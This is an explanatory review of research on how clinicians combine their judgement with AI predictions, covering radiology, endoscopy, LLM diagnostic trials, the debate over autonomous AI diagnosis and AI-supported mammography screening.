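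Middling predictions may also have done harm simply because the AI's probabilities were too high. In the part of the experiment where radiologists saw each patient once, those probabilities averaged about 31%, while the panel found the two main conditions in about 15% of cases. A radiologist who took a prediction of 35% literally would have overestimated the chance of disease even before combining it with her own reading of the film.

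### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If clinicians combine evidence badly, it may be better to divide the cases between them and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best division for cloudy areas in the lungs. For each level of AI prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who could see the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis, a ratio they estimated from the radiologists' choices.

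If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because radiologists' time costs more than the errors they would prevent. If a missed diagnosis is very costly, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction.

The reason is that radiologists with AI rarely did better than both the AI alone and radiologists alone. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, seeing its prediction helped radiologists, but they still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI was uncertain, they did better without it. The most accurate way of dividing cases between radiologists and AI led to fewer serious errors than having radiologists read everything unaided, and saved about $5 of radiologist time per patient.

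The best division of cases is quite different for an ideal reader. Once a missed diagnosis costs more than $100, the share of cases that should go to a reader with AI rises steeply. Even at $10,000, 21% should go to the AI alone, because the reader would spend time only to reach the same decision. The argument for keeping the AI's predictions from radiologists therefore depends on the mistakes they make now, and it would weaken if they learned to avoid them.

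Some of the savings may also be hard to achieve in practice. The calculation handles one condition at a time, but letting the AI decide one condition saves little if a radiologist still has to read the same film for another. Radiologists might read differently if they knew the AI had already decided the easy cases. A hospital would also need legal permission to let the AI decide alone.

### Experience does not predict who benefits

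A hospital might try to avoid the problem by showing AI predictions only to the clinicians who benefit from them, but it would first have to identify them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such clinicians among 140 of the same radiologists, this time using all 15 chest X-ray findings for which the AI gave predictions.

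The effect of AI varied between radiologists, from a 1.4-point reduction in average error to a 1.3-point increase, on a scale from 0 to 100. Radiologists with more than six years of experience did not benefit measurably more or less than those with fewer. Specialising in chest radiology made no clear difference, and neither did having used AI tools before. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out small differences.

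Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more from AI either, although measuring skill and benefit on the same patients would have suggested that they did. A radiologist who does badly on a set of films is partly unskilled and partly unlucky. When she reads the same films again with AI, her luck will probably be closer to average, and the improvement will look like a benefit of the AI. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another. The strong apparent link between low skill and greater benefit then shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Many studies that report the greatest benefits for the weakest readers could have the same flaw.

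This finding can be reconciled with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions hurt inexperienced radiologists the most. Less experienced readers may gain more from right predictions and lose more from wrong ones, so their average effect is similar to everyone else's.

The size of the AI's error predicted its effect much better. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by 16.8 points. Errors that large occurred in only 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in the group with small errors. Although radiologists gave the AI little weight on average, its worst mistakes still made their readings less accurate.

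Predictions that were too high also did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from these patterns, because the AI's errors tend to occur in particular kinds of cases. Even so, seniority and past accuracy don't show which radiologists benefit, so a hospital would have to test each one with and without the AI, on enough patients to separate a real effect from luck.

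### When clinicians reject right advice

Probability estimates may not show what happens to the final diagnosis. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists watched 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They judged whether each video showed early cancer or precancerous change, once without AI and once with a system that highlighted suspicious areas.

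The study reports that examiners disregarded correct AI advice in 16% of cases. That figure is a share of all decisions, including those in which the AI was wrong and those in which the examiner already agreed with it. The counts behind it give a clearer picture of under-reliance:

| Answer without AI | AI | Decisions | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 |
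| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 |
| Total | | 1,034 | 770 |

When the examiner was wrong at first and the AI was right, the examiner switched to the right answer in 86 of 240 decisions, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 36%. When the examiner was right at first and the AI was wrong, the examiner kept the right answer in 50 of 70 decisions, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 71%. Accuracy rose from 69% without AI to 74% with it, but would have reached 85% if examiners had always copied the AI.

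Under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. Examiners kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice 154 times, and switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 20 times. These counts don't separate missed cancers from false alarms, so they don't show which mistakes would have mattered most to patients.

Some changes had nothing to do with following the AI. In 11 decisions, the examiner was right without AI, the AI agreed, and the examiner still ended up wrong. Roser and colleagues attribute these to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust a program's advice, but inconsistency between two viewings seems just as likely. (The study's summary also says that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. In fact, these 11 cases are 9% of all changed decisions. Of the 710 initially correct diagnoses, 31 became incorrect, or about 4%.)

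The four experts adopted the AI's correct answer in 28% of the decisions where they had been wrong, compared with 38% for the other examiners. With so few experts, the difference could easily be due to chance. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, examiners often could not give a specific reason and said it "did not feel right".

The examiners may have given more weight to the AI's highlighting when it stayed on the screen than when it flickered. This would be reasonable, because flickering probably indicates that the AI is uncertain. Steady highlighting accompanied 82% of the changes from wrong to right, but only 38% of the changes from right to wrong. However, the study had no break between the two viewings, so examiners may have remembered the videos. When they watched with the AI first and then without it, their confidence fell but their accuracy did not, perhaps because they remembered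 its answers.

### Distrust of the AI, or too much trust in oneself?

Clinicians may give an AI too little weight because they doubt it or because they overrate their own judgement, and these causes would need different remedies. The low estimate of b in the radiology experiment suggests that participants doubted the AI, but only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought it was inaccurate.

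In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from an online experiment in which untrained people judged whether statements were true. The participants also responded too little to the AI, but almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information. Apart from this overconfidence, they gave the AI about the right weight.

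That experiment supports part of the radiology result. The best policy was again to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those uncertain cases added almost nothing. But when people had to make every decision themselves, they did significantly better with the AI's predictions, so hiding predictions is not always best when a clinician must decide every case. However, fact-checking is quite different from radiology, and the participants had no professional judgement to defend.

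People may not give an AI's opinion a fixed weight. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), 377 laypeople estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's opinion and could then revise their estimate. When the AI disagreed with people who were nearly certain that the person was under 21, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. People who leaned only slightly the opposite way from the AI changed their estimates by about eight percentage points. When the AI agreed with people who were already nearly certain, their estimates barely changed.

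A model with fixed weights predicts the reverse, with small changes in probability near certainty and larger ones in the middle. The participants' large changes were not necessarily mistakes. Only 62% of their initial judgements were on the right side of 50%, compared with 76% of the AI's, so someone who claims to be 97.5% sure should probably change their estimate a lot when the AI disagrees.

If radiologists revise their estimates in the same way, the figure of 0.26 is an average over cases in which they changed them a lot and cases in which they hardly changed them. This would help explain how clinicians can follow a badly wrong AI in one case and ignore a correct one in the next. However, Agarwal and colleagues tested a more flexible version of their model and found that the simple one described radiologists' decisions well.

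### Would the results hold with other standards and newer AI?

The claim that the AI beat 78% of radiologists depends on treating the panel's opinion as the correct answer. The panel's five members worked from X-rays and histories, without biopsies or later outcomes, and in more than a quarter of cases their average estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 50%. When the investigators instead used the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment as the standard, the AI fell to between the 43rd and 48th percentile, slightly below the typical radiologist.

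The finding of no average benefit is more robust. Across six other ways of setting the standard or adjusting the radiologists' answers, the effect of showing radiologists the AI's prediction ranged from an improvement of 0.006 to a deterioration of 0.019, so none showed a large benefit.

CheXpert is also an old model, from 2019, that reads images of only 320 by 320 pixels and gives probabilities without any explanation. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, and many can now read the clinical history too. Access to the history would make their predictions more accurate, but it would leave the radiologist with less information that the model lacks.

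Amin and colleagues work out what would happen if AI improved but people kept ignoring the overlap between its information and their own. They treat the benefit of AI as the value of the information it adds, minus a penalty for using it badly. If the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps. If it is moderate, a weak AI does harm, and a person with AI becomes the best option only once the AI is good enough. If it is large, the best option switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually becomes the best option if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

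This theoretical result rests on simplified assumptions, but the fact-checking experiment illustrates it. Its investigators estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026. With the newer model, the best policy would still send some cases to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case. The same may not happen in medicine, because radiologists have access to patients and records that fact-checkers lack.

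### Could training correct the errors?

Training could at most close the gap between the radiologists and the ideal reader, but the radiology experiment tested no training beyond its introduction, which was already fairly thorough. Participants learned how the AI worked, saw its accuracy for each condition, looked at 50 example films with its predictions and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. Some could also win $120 for accurate answers, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy.

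Telling people how accurate an AI is may not be enough to improve how they use its predictions. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and reminded them in every round how often it was right for people over and under 21. Those participants revised their estimates in much the same way as the others and were no more accurate. The way participants revised their estimates also didn't change noticeably over 160 rounds, but they never found out whether they had been right, so they had little to learn from.

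Roser and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians about the limits of AI, reviewing cases in which it typically fails, and practising on simulated cases with immediate feedback. Feedback seems the most promising of these, provided that it shows clinicians how much the AI's prediction adds to their own judgement. A radiologist cannot learn this from the AI's overall accuracy, which measures only how good its predictions are on their own. She would need to go back to films that she had given about a 20% chance of disease and see how many of those patients had the disease when the AI's probability was high, and how many when it was low.

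## Which way of bringing AI into a case gives the best final decision?

Physicians usually score higher on written cases with a large language model than without one, but in the trials so far they have not outscored the model working alone. In one trial, physicians did about equally well on average whether they saw the AI's answer before or after writing their own.

There are four ways to use AI in the case of the 70-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness. With open access, her physician can ask a chatbot anything about the case, or nothing. In an AI-first procedure, the physician reads the AI's list of diagnoses before writing their own. In a clinician-first procedure, the physician commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and can revise. With AI alone, nobody reviews the AI's answer.

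### Open access to a chatbot

The best-known trial of open access dates from late 2023, and the model it tested is now several generations old. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. This is the trial Sánchez describes. Median scores were 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The adjusted difference between the physician groups was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

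GPT-4's 92% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. Each answer could earn 19 points: 15 for naming three plausible diagnoses and listing the findings for and against each, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. An LLM answers every part thoroughly, while a physician with ten minutes per case may not write down what seems obvious. The figure also comes from only 18 answers, and GPT-4's advantage over physicians without AI could be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points.

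Still, the physicians had access to a model that scored far better than they did, and it hardly helped them. All the physicians whose transcripts survived had used it. Goh and colleagues suspect that the physicians asked poor questions, since they had no training, while the investigators had refined their own prompt by trial and error. But the physicians may also have read good answers and discounted them, as radiologists and endoscopists did in other experiments. Better prompts would solve only the first problem, and we can't distinguish the two from the trial's results.

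Diagnosis is only part of the final decision. In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided what to do for five patients as new information arrived in stages. Such questions often have no single right answer. For a patient with a 2 cm nodule in the upper lung, the best choice could be an immediate biopsy if he is unlikely to come back, a scheduled biopsy if the clinic can make sure he returns, a PET scan if he is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, or repeat imaging if he doesn't have long to live.

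Here physicians did score higher with GPT-4, at 43.0% compared with 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). However, graders gave credit for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, which favours long answers. Adjusting for length cut the difference to 3.7 points, but this may understate the benefit, because useful extra suggestions also make an answer longer. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes more on each case. Graders judged that just under 8% of answers could cause severe harm, whether or not physicians used GPT-4.

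The largest gain was in a study of 58 physicians in Pakistan, run by the group that planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. This study tested ordinary access to GPT-4o, a later model. Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with conventional online resources, according to LUMS, the university where the group's leader, Ihsan Qazi, works.

Like the physicians in the planted-error trial, all the physicians in this trial had completed 20 hours of training in using LLMs. Because both groups had the same training, the trial measures how much GPT-4o helps trained physicians. It can't show whether the American physicians gained so little because they had no training. There was also much more room for improvement in this trial, where physicians without AI scored 43%, compared with 74% in the American trial.

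### AI first or clinician first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, replaced open access to the AI with a fixed procedure. They kept Goh's six vignettes and 19-point scale, but wrote a long prompt that made GPT-4 analyse each case and then compare its analysis with the physician's. Of 70 American physicians, 27 pasted in each case and read the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources, then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis and could revise. The system could also produce a table showing which diagnoses came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short criticism of each.

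The average score was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the clinician first. That three-point difference could easily be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

The 43 clinician-first physicians averaged 75% on their first answers, which they gave using conventional resources alone, before seeing the AI's. The seven-point gain in that group therefore compares physicians with themselves, which removes differences in skill but includes any improvement from thinking about the case again. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how large that improvement was.

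The physicians also knew they could revise their first answers, so they may have put less effort into them. But those answers scored about as well as those of the physicians without AI in Goh's trial, so any effect was probably small.

Seeing the AI's analysis helped most with the final diagnosis and next steps. Everett and colleagues call this part of the score clinically actionable, and it is worth four of the 19 points. In the clinician-first group, it rose in 52 cases (36%), by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12 cases (8%), by a total of 13. Eleven of the 12 losses were single points, so the AI rarely turned a good answer into a bad one. The AI-first group scored higher still on this part, by 8.9 percentage points (1.1 to 16).

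Everett and colleagues credit their tailored prompt for the improvement over Goh's trial, because GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both trials. That is plausible, but their trial had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot. Their physicians also watched a demonstration of how to paste the entire vignette into the system, and more of them had used generative AI before. Giving the model the whole case may have mattered more than anything in the prompt.

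#### When the second opinion is an echo

The clinician-first procedure had a flaw that doesn't show up in the scores. The prompt told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in its input, and telling an LLM to ignore part of its input is a weak safeguard.

Everett and colleagues compared 29 of these analyses with 29 from the AI-first group, where the AI had received only the vignette. All 58 came from two of the six vignettes. When the AI's input included the physician's answers, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% in the AI-first group. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

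An echoed diagnosis may still be right, and since the AI listed five diagnoses, it could repeat the physician's three and still add two. But the AI's agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, as it is for the physician who types her suspicion into a chatbot before asking for a diagnosis. Software could prevent the echoing by sending the AI only the case and holding back its analysis until the physician has answered.

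#### Why the better order depends on the AI

The AI scored higher than the physicians on these vignettes, so almost any procedure that moved them towards its answers would have raised their scores. Reading the AI's analysis first may move them furthest, through anchoring.

Suppose that physicians who see the AI's answer first follow it in 90% of disagreements, that those who answer first follow it in 60%, and that neither group can tell when it is wrong. Consider 100 disagreements in which either the AI or the physician is right:

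| Disagreements in which the AI is right | Right decisions, AI first | Right decisions, clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 54 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 42 | 48 |

Showing clinicians the AI's answer first gives more accurate final decisions whenever the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements. But the AI may do worse on a hospital's unusual patients than on typical ones, and there the same habit of following it would lower accuracy. Everett's trial can't show this because nobody planted errors in the AI's analyses. In the radiography experiment where participants answered before seeing AI feedback, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by less than five points. This is some reason to have clinicians answer first where the AI's errors are common or dangerous.

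Going first also leaves a record of the physician's unaided answer, which a hospital needs to calculate RAIR and RSR.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In all of these trials, someone else had already questioned and examined the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that works during the consultation itself. It transcribes the conversation and displays a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to perform. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM, and had the assistant in a randomly selected subset. The assistant processed only the conversation, so it had no information about a rash if the physician never asked about one.

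Physicians could list up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, their lists included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it (a difference of 12.3 points, 2.7 to 22.6). They put the correct diagnosis first in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 48% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant. The physicians without the assistant could not look anything up, which makes this an easier comparison for the AI than Goh's or Everett's. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

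The study measured over-reliance unusually well because the assistant also ran in the background during the unaided consultations, hidden from the physicians. This showed how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI on their own. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they couldn't. Only the difference of 17 points can reflect over-reliance, and it is imprecise (−2.7 to 36.8 after adjustment).

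In the same counts, when the AI's leading suggestion was right, physicians matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if they saw it and 47 of 73 (64%) if they didn't, a rise of 18 points. Physicians who saw the suggestion thus shifted towards it about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. They seem to have benefited because the AI was right more often than wrong, not because they could tell good suggestions from bad.

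The assistant appeared to help by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and to do harm by 8 points on the easiest quarter. Both figures are probably exaggerated. Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case as hard if the unaided physicians did badly on it, but each case had only about three unaided consultations, so which cases counted as hard or easy depended heavily on luck. The finding that the assistant helped the weakest physicians most has the same flaw. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of radiologists by measuring skill and benefit on different patients.

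### Does the clinician's final say add accuracy?

In every arrangement except AI alone, the clinician can overrule the AI. The scores give little sign that this adds accuracy:

| Trial | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, management decisions | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician first | 82% | 87% |

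The first row gives medians and the others give averages. Everett's summary compares a rounded median of 90% for AI alone (89.5% before rounding) with averages of 85% and 82%. The average for AI alone was 87%, based on 30 answers, so AI-first physicians scored only about two points lower than the AI, a gap that could be due to chance. The management trial's results are compatible with physicians using GPT-4 scoring anywhere from nine points lower than the model alone to seven points higher. In the voice-assistant study, physicians with the assistant also did not differ measurably from the assistant alone.

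A tie with the AI can come about in two very different ways. Physicians could copy its answers every time, or they could correct some of its errors and spoil an equal number of its right answers. Whether their final say adds accuracy depends on this balance:

accuracy with a final say = AI's accuracy + errors the clinician corrects − right answers the clinician overturns

A clinician who reviews a more accurate AI must overrule it much more selectively to avoid lowering its accuracy. Suppose an AI is right for 90 of 100 patients and the clinician corrects three of its ten errors. If she also overturns three of its 90 right answers, or one in 30, the final decisions are no more accurate than the AI's. If a better AI is right for 98 patients and she still corrects 30% of its errors, overturning only about one right answer in 160 cancels the improvement.

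Clinicians can fall far short of this. In Roser and colleagues' study of Barrett's oesophagus, examiners with AI were right in 55 of the 154 decisions the AI got wrong. But they were wrong in 165 of the 880 it got right, so they introduced three errors for each one they avoided.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) carried out a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone.

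A physician using AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than she would without it. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with LLMs outperformed clinicians without them on average, though the size of the benefit varied and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. So if the law or the hospital requires a physician to decide, giving her the AI's answer will usually help. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues raises the possibility that physicians shouldn't decide every case, and Agarwal and colleagues concluded the same when they divided chest X-rays between radiologists and AI.

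### How far ahead AI can be

The GPT-4 trials used models that developers have since replaced. In October 2026, Microsoft published a test of a newer system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO runs several AI agents that imitate a panel of doctors by questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses.

The test introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) also differs from an ordinary vignette because the physician or AI must ask for each piece of information and pay an estimated price for each medical test. For example, someone who doesn't ask about recent travel never learns that the patient has been to Brazil. This partly answers the complaint that vignettes supply information a clinician would have to gather.

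EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

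The comparison depends heavily on what the physicians may use. In an earlier version of the study, the AI was four times as accurate as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. When physicians could use references, the AI was about 2.3 times as accurate on the complex cases. The physicians were also generalists, who in practice would send many of these patients to specialists, and the test included no specialist teams. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison because generalists treat such patients themselves, and the gap on those cases was still 33 points.

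Much of MAI-DxO's performance comes from its underlying models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and its panel of agents improved on what those models could do alone. The 2025 version raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 points.

No physicians used MAI-DxO in the test, so it doesn't show whether giving a physician the final say would help or hurt, but it does show how hard it would be to help. If the AI is right for 80 of 100 emergency patients, a physician is right for 47, and their errors are independent, then only the AI would be right for about 42 patients and only the physician for about nine. A physician who always insisted on her own diagnosis would get those 42 wrong to gain nine. If she could always tell when she was right and the AI was wrong, the total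 would rise from 80 to 89. In practice, the same patients tend to be difficult for both, so she could probably correct the AI's diagnosis for fewer than nine.

### The argument for AI alone

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) draw on results like these in a *JAMA* opinion article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that AI already rivals or beats physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, they say, a physician who supervises it is more likely to introduce errors than to remove them. They expect AI to be ready to handle some clinical work alone by 2030.

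They argue that supervision would fail because of deskilling and algorithm aversion, which is strongest in experts. They cite chess as a precedent. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 computers did better without human partners.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check how the four chose their evidence, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they rely on Goh's trial, in which GPT-4, an equally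 old model, scored 92%.

Most of their other evidence doesn't test supervision. They cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 16% of a subset. They also cite a trial in which a voice-based AI brought patients with diabetes to the right insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Both results are impressive, but they compare AI with physicians who had no AI. To show that supervision makes AI worse, a study has to compare AI alone with physicians who use it, as Goh's trial and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues do. Among such comparisons, the 16-point deficit in Goh's trial is an outlier, and the deficit nearly disappeared in Everett's trial, where physicians followed a better procedure.

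#### What the vignettes leave out

Critics reply that vignettes skip the hardest part of the work, taking the history, and present the results in the kind of orderly prose LLMs were trained on. Real patients forget the name of a drug, describe chest pain as indigestion, or mention the important symptom only as they are leaving. MAI-DxO's test and the voice-assistant study address this problem only partly, because their patients are programs or written records. If an AI does much worse with real patients, a clinician who gathers the information could be indispensable. That would justify having her take the history and examine the patient, but it wouldn't by itself justify letting her overrule the AI's diagnosis.

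In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), Ranji objects that a better diagnosis or a more complete treatment plan doesn't guarantee a healthier patient. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment but didn't lower the rate of treatment failure. This weakens the claim that AI alone would give better care. The objection applies equally to claims for physicians using AI, which also rest mostly on scores for diagnoses and treatment plans.

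#### Patients' values

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. Many people wouldn't, and a patient may reasonably prefer a human doctor even if that means some loss of accuracy. But this is a reason to offer patients the choice, and they should be told about the loss of accuracy.

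The right decision also depends on the patient's values. Even though the 2 cm nodule is probably cancer, whether to biopsy it also depends on how the patient feels about surgery and how long he is likely to live. A doctor who knows him may be better than a program at finding this out. He could still get the best estimate of his cancer risk from the AI alone, then decide with his doctor what to do. Patients' values are therefore a much stronger reason for human control over the choice of treatment than over the diagnosis.

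#### Rare failures

An average can hide a few terrible mistakes. Even Emanuel and colleagues accept that LLMs remain unpredictable under adversarial testing, in which investigators try to provoke errors. In Everett's trial, the AI could give different diagnoses for the same vignette, and it misclassified one patient's temperature of 99.6 °F as a fever. The physician using it noticed that the temperature was below the threshold and corrected the error.

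Qazi's trial offers the best evidence that physicians can contribute to the final decision. GPT-4o alone outscored the physicians who used it, but physicians did better than GPT-4o in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that GPT-4o seems to have missed. Some of the 31% must be luck, since scores vary from one answer to the next, and the pattern in these cases emerged only afterwards. But if physicians could recognise such cases in advance, they could concentrate on them and leave the rest to GPT-4o.

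Giving physicians the final say could also be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy. For example, an AI might make 50 errors in 1,000 patients, two of them life-threatening. A physician who catches those two but overturns ten right answers, each leading to an unnecessary scan, would get eight more patients wrong than the AI alone but still do more good than harm. This benefit depends on her catching the two life-threatening errors, and experiments with planted errors suggest that clinicians often miss an AI's mistakes. They may be even less alert to mistakes that occur once in 500 patients.

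None of these trials measured how often physicians catch an AI's dangerous errors, and Microsoft's next study may not either. Microsoft plans to have patients at a Boston hospital talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. To test the argument for using AI alone, the researchers would also need to let physicians see and overrule MAI-DxO's assessments, and record how serious each error was.

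## What happens to final decisions when AI is used in routine care?

In routine care, AI has helped clinicians find more small abnormalities during screening. The results are weaker for tools that work with text. These tools have improved clinicians' notes and shortened consultations, but a randomised trial of more than 9,000 patients found no clear benefit to patients' health.

In most vignette trials, physicians have time set aside for the case and choose how to question the AI. In a clinic, a procedure designed in advance usually determines which cases a clinician reads, when the AI's output appears and what happens if she ignores it.

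### The route of a mammogram through the MASAI trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, compared this with a procedure that has four steps:

1. A commercial program, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. The score determines the number of readers. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
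3. The radiologist can see the score from the start but reads the images without any marks. She then switches on the program's marks, which highlight suspicious spots in examinations that score 8 or more.
4. She clears the woman, recalls her for further tests or refers a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The trial's instructions were to recall the most suspicious 1% of examinations unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

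The procedure combines the AI-first and clinician-first approaches, because the radiologist sees the score before reading the images and the marks afterwards. Hernström and colleagues showed the score early to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should recall fewer healthy women if they know that cancer is rare among low scores, and should search harder when they see a high score. This kind of influence was studied as a danger in the experiments with planted errors, and it could be one here too. If the program gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the images, and she has been told that they are probably normal.

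That risk makes interval cancers important. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the figures in the last row:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
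| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, mainly because more than nine in ten examinations needed one reader instead of two. The percentage of time saved could be larger or smaller than the reduction in readings.

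The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it did. The estimated change was a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial doesn't show that the rate fell. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as a 12% reduction, and the headline of The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* also presents it as a reduction.

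The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers initially. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would have been found later or cancers that would never have made the woman ill. Finding the second kind is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that does only harm. In the trial's sensitivity figures (80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it), every cancer found counts as a success, including any that were overdiagnosed.

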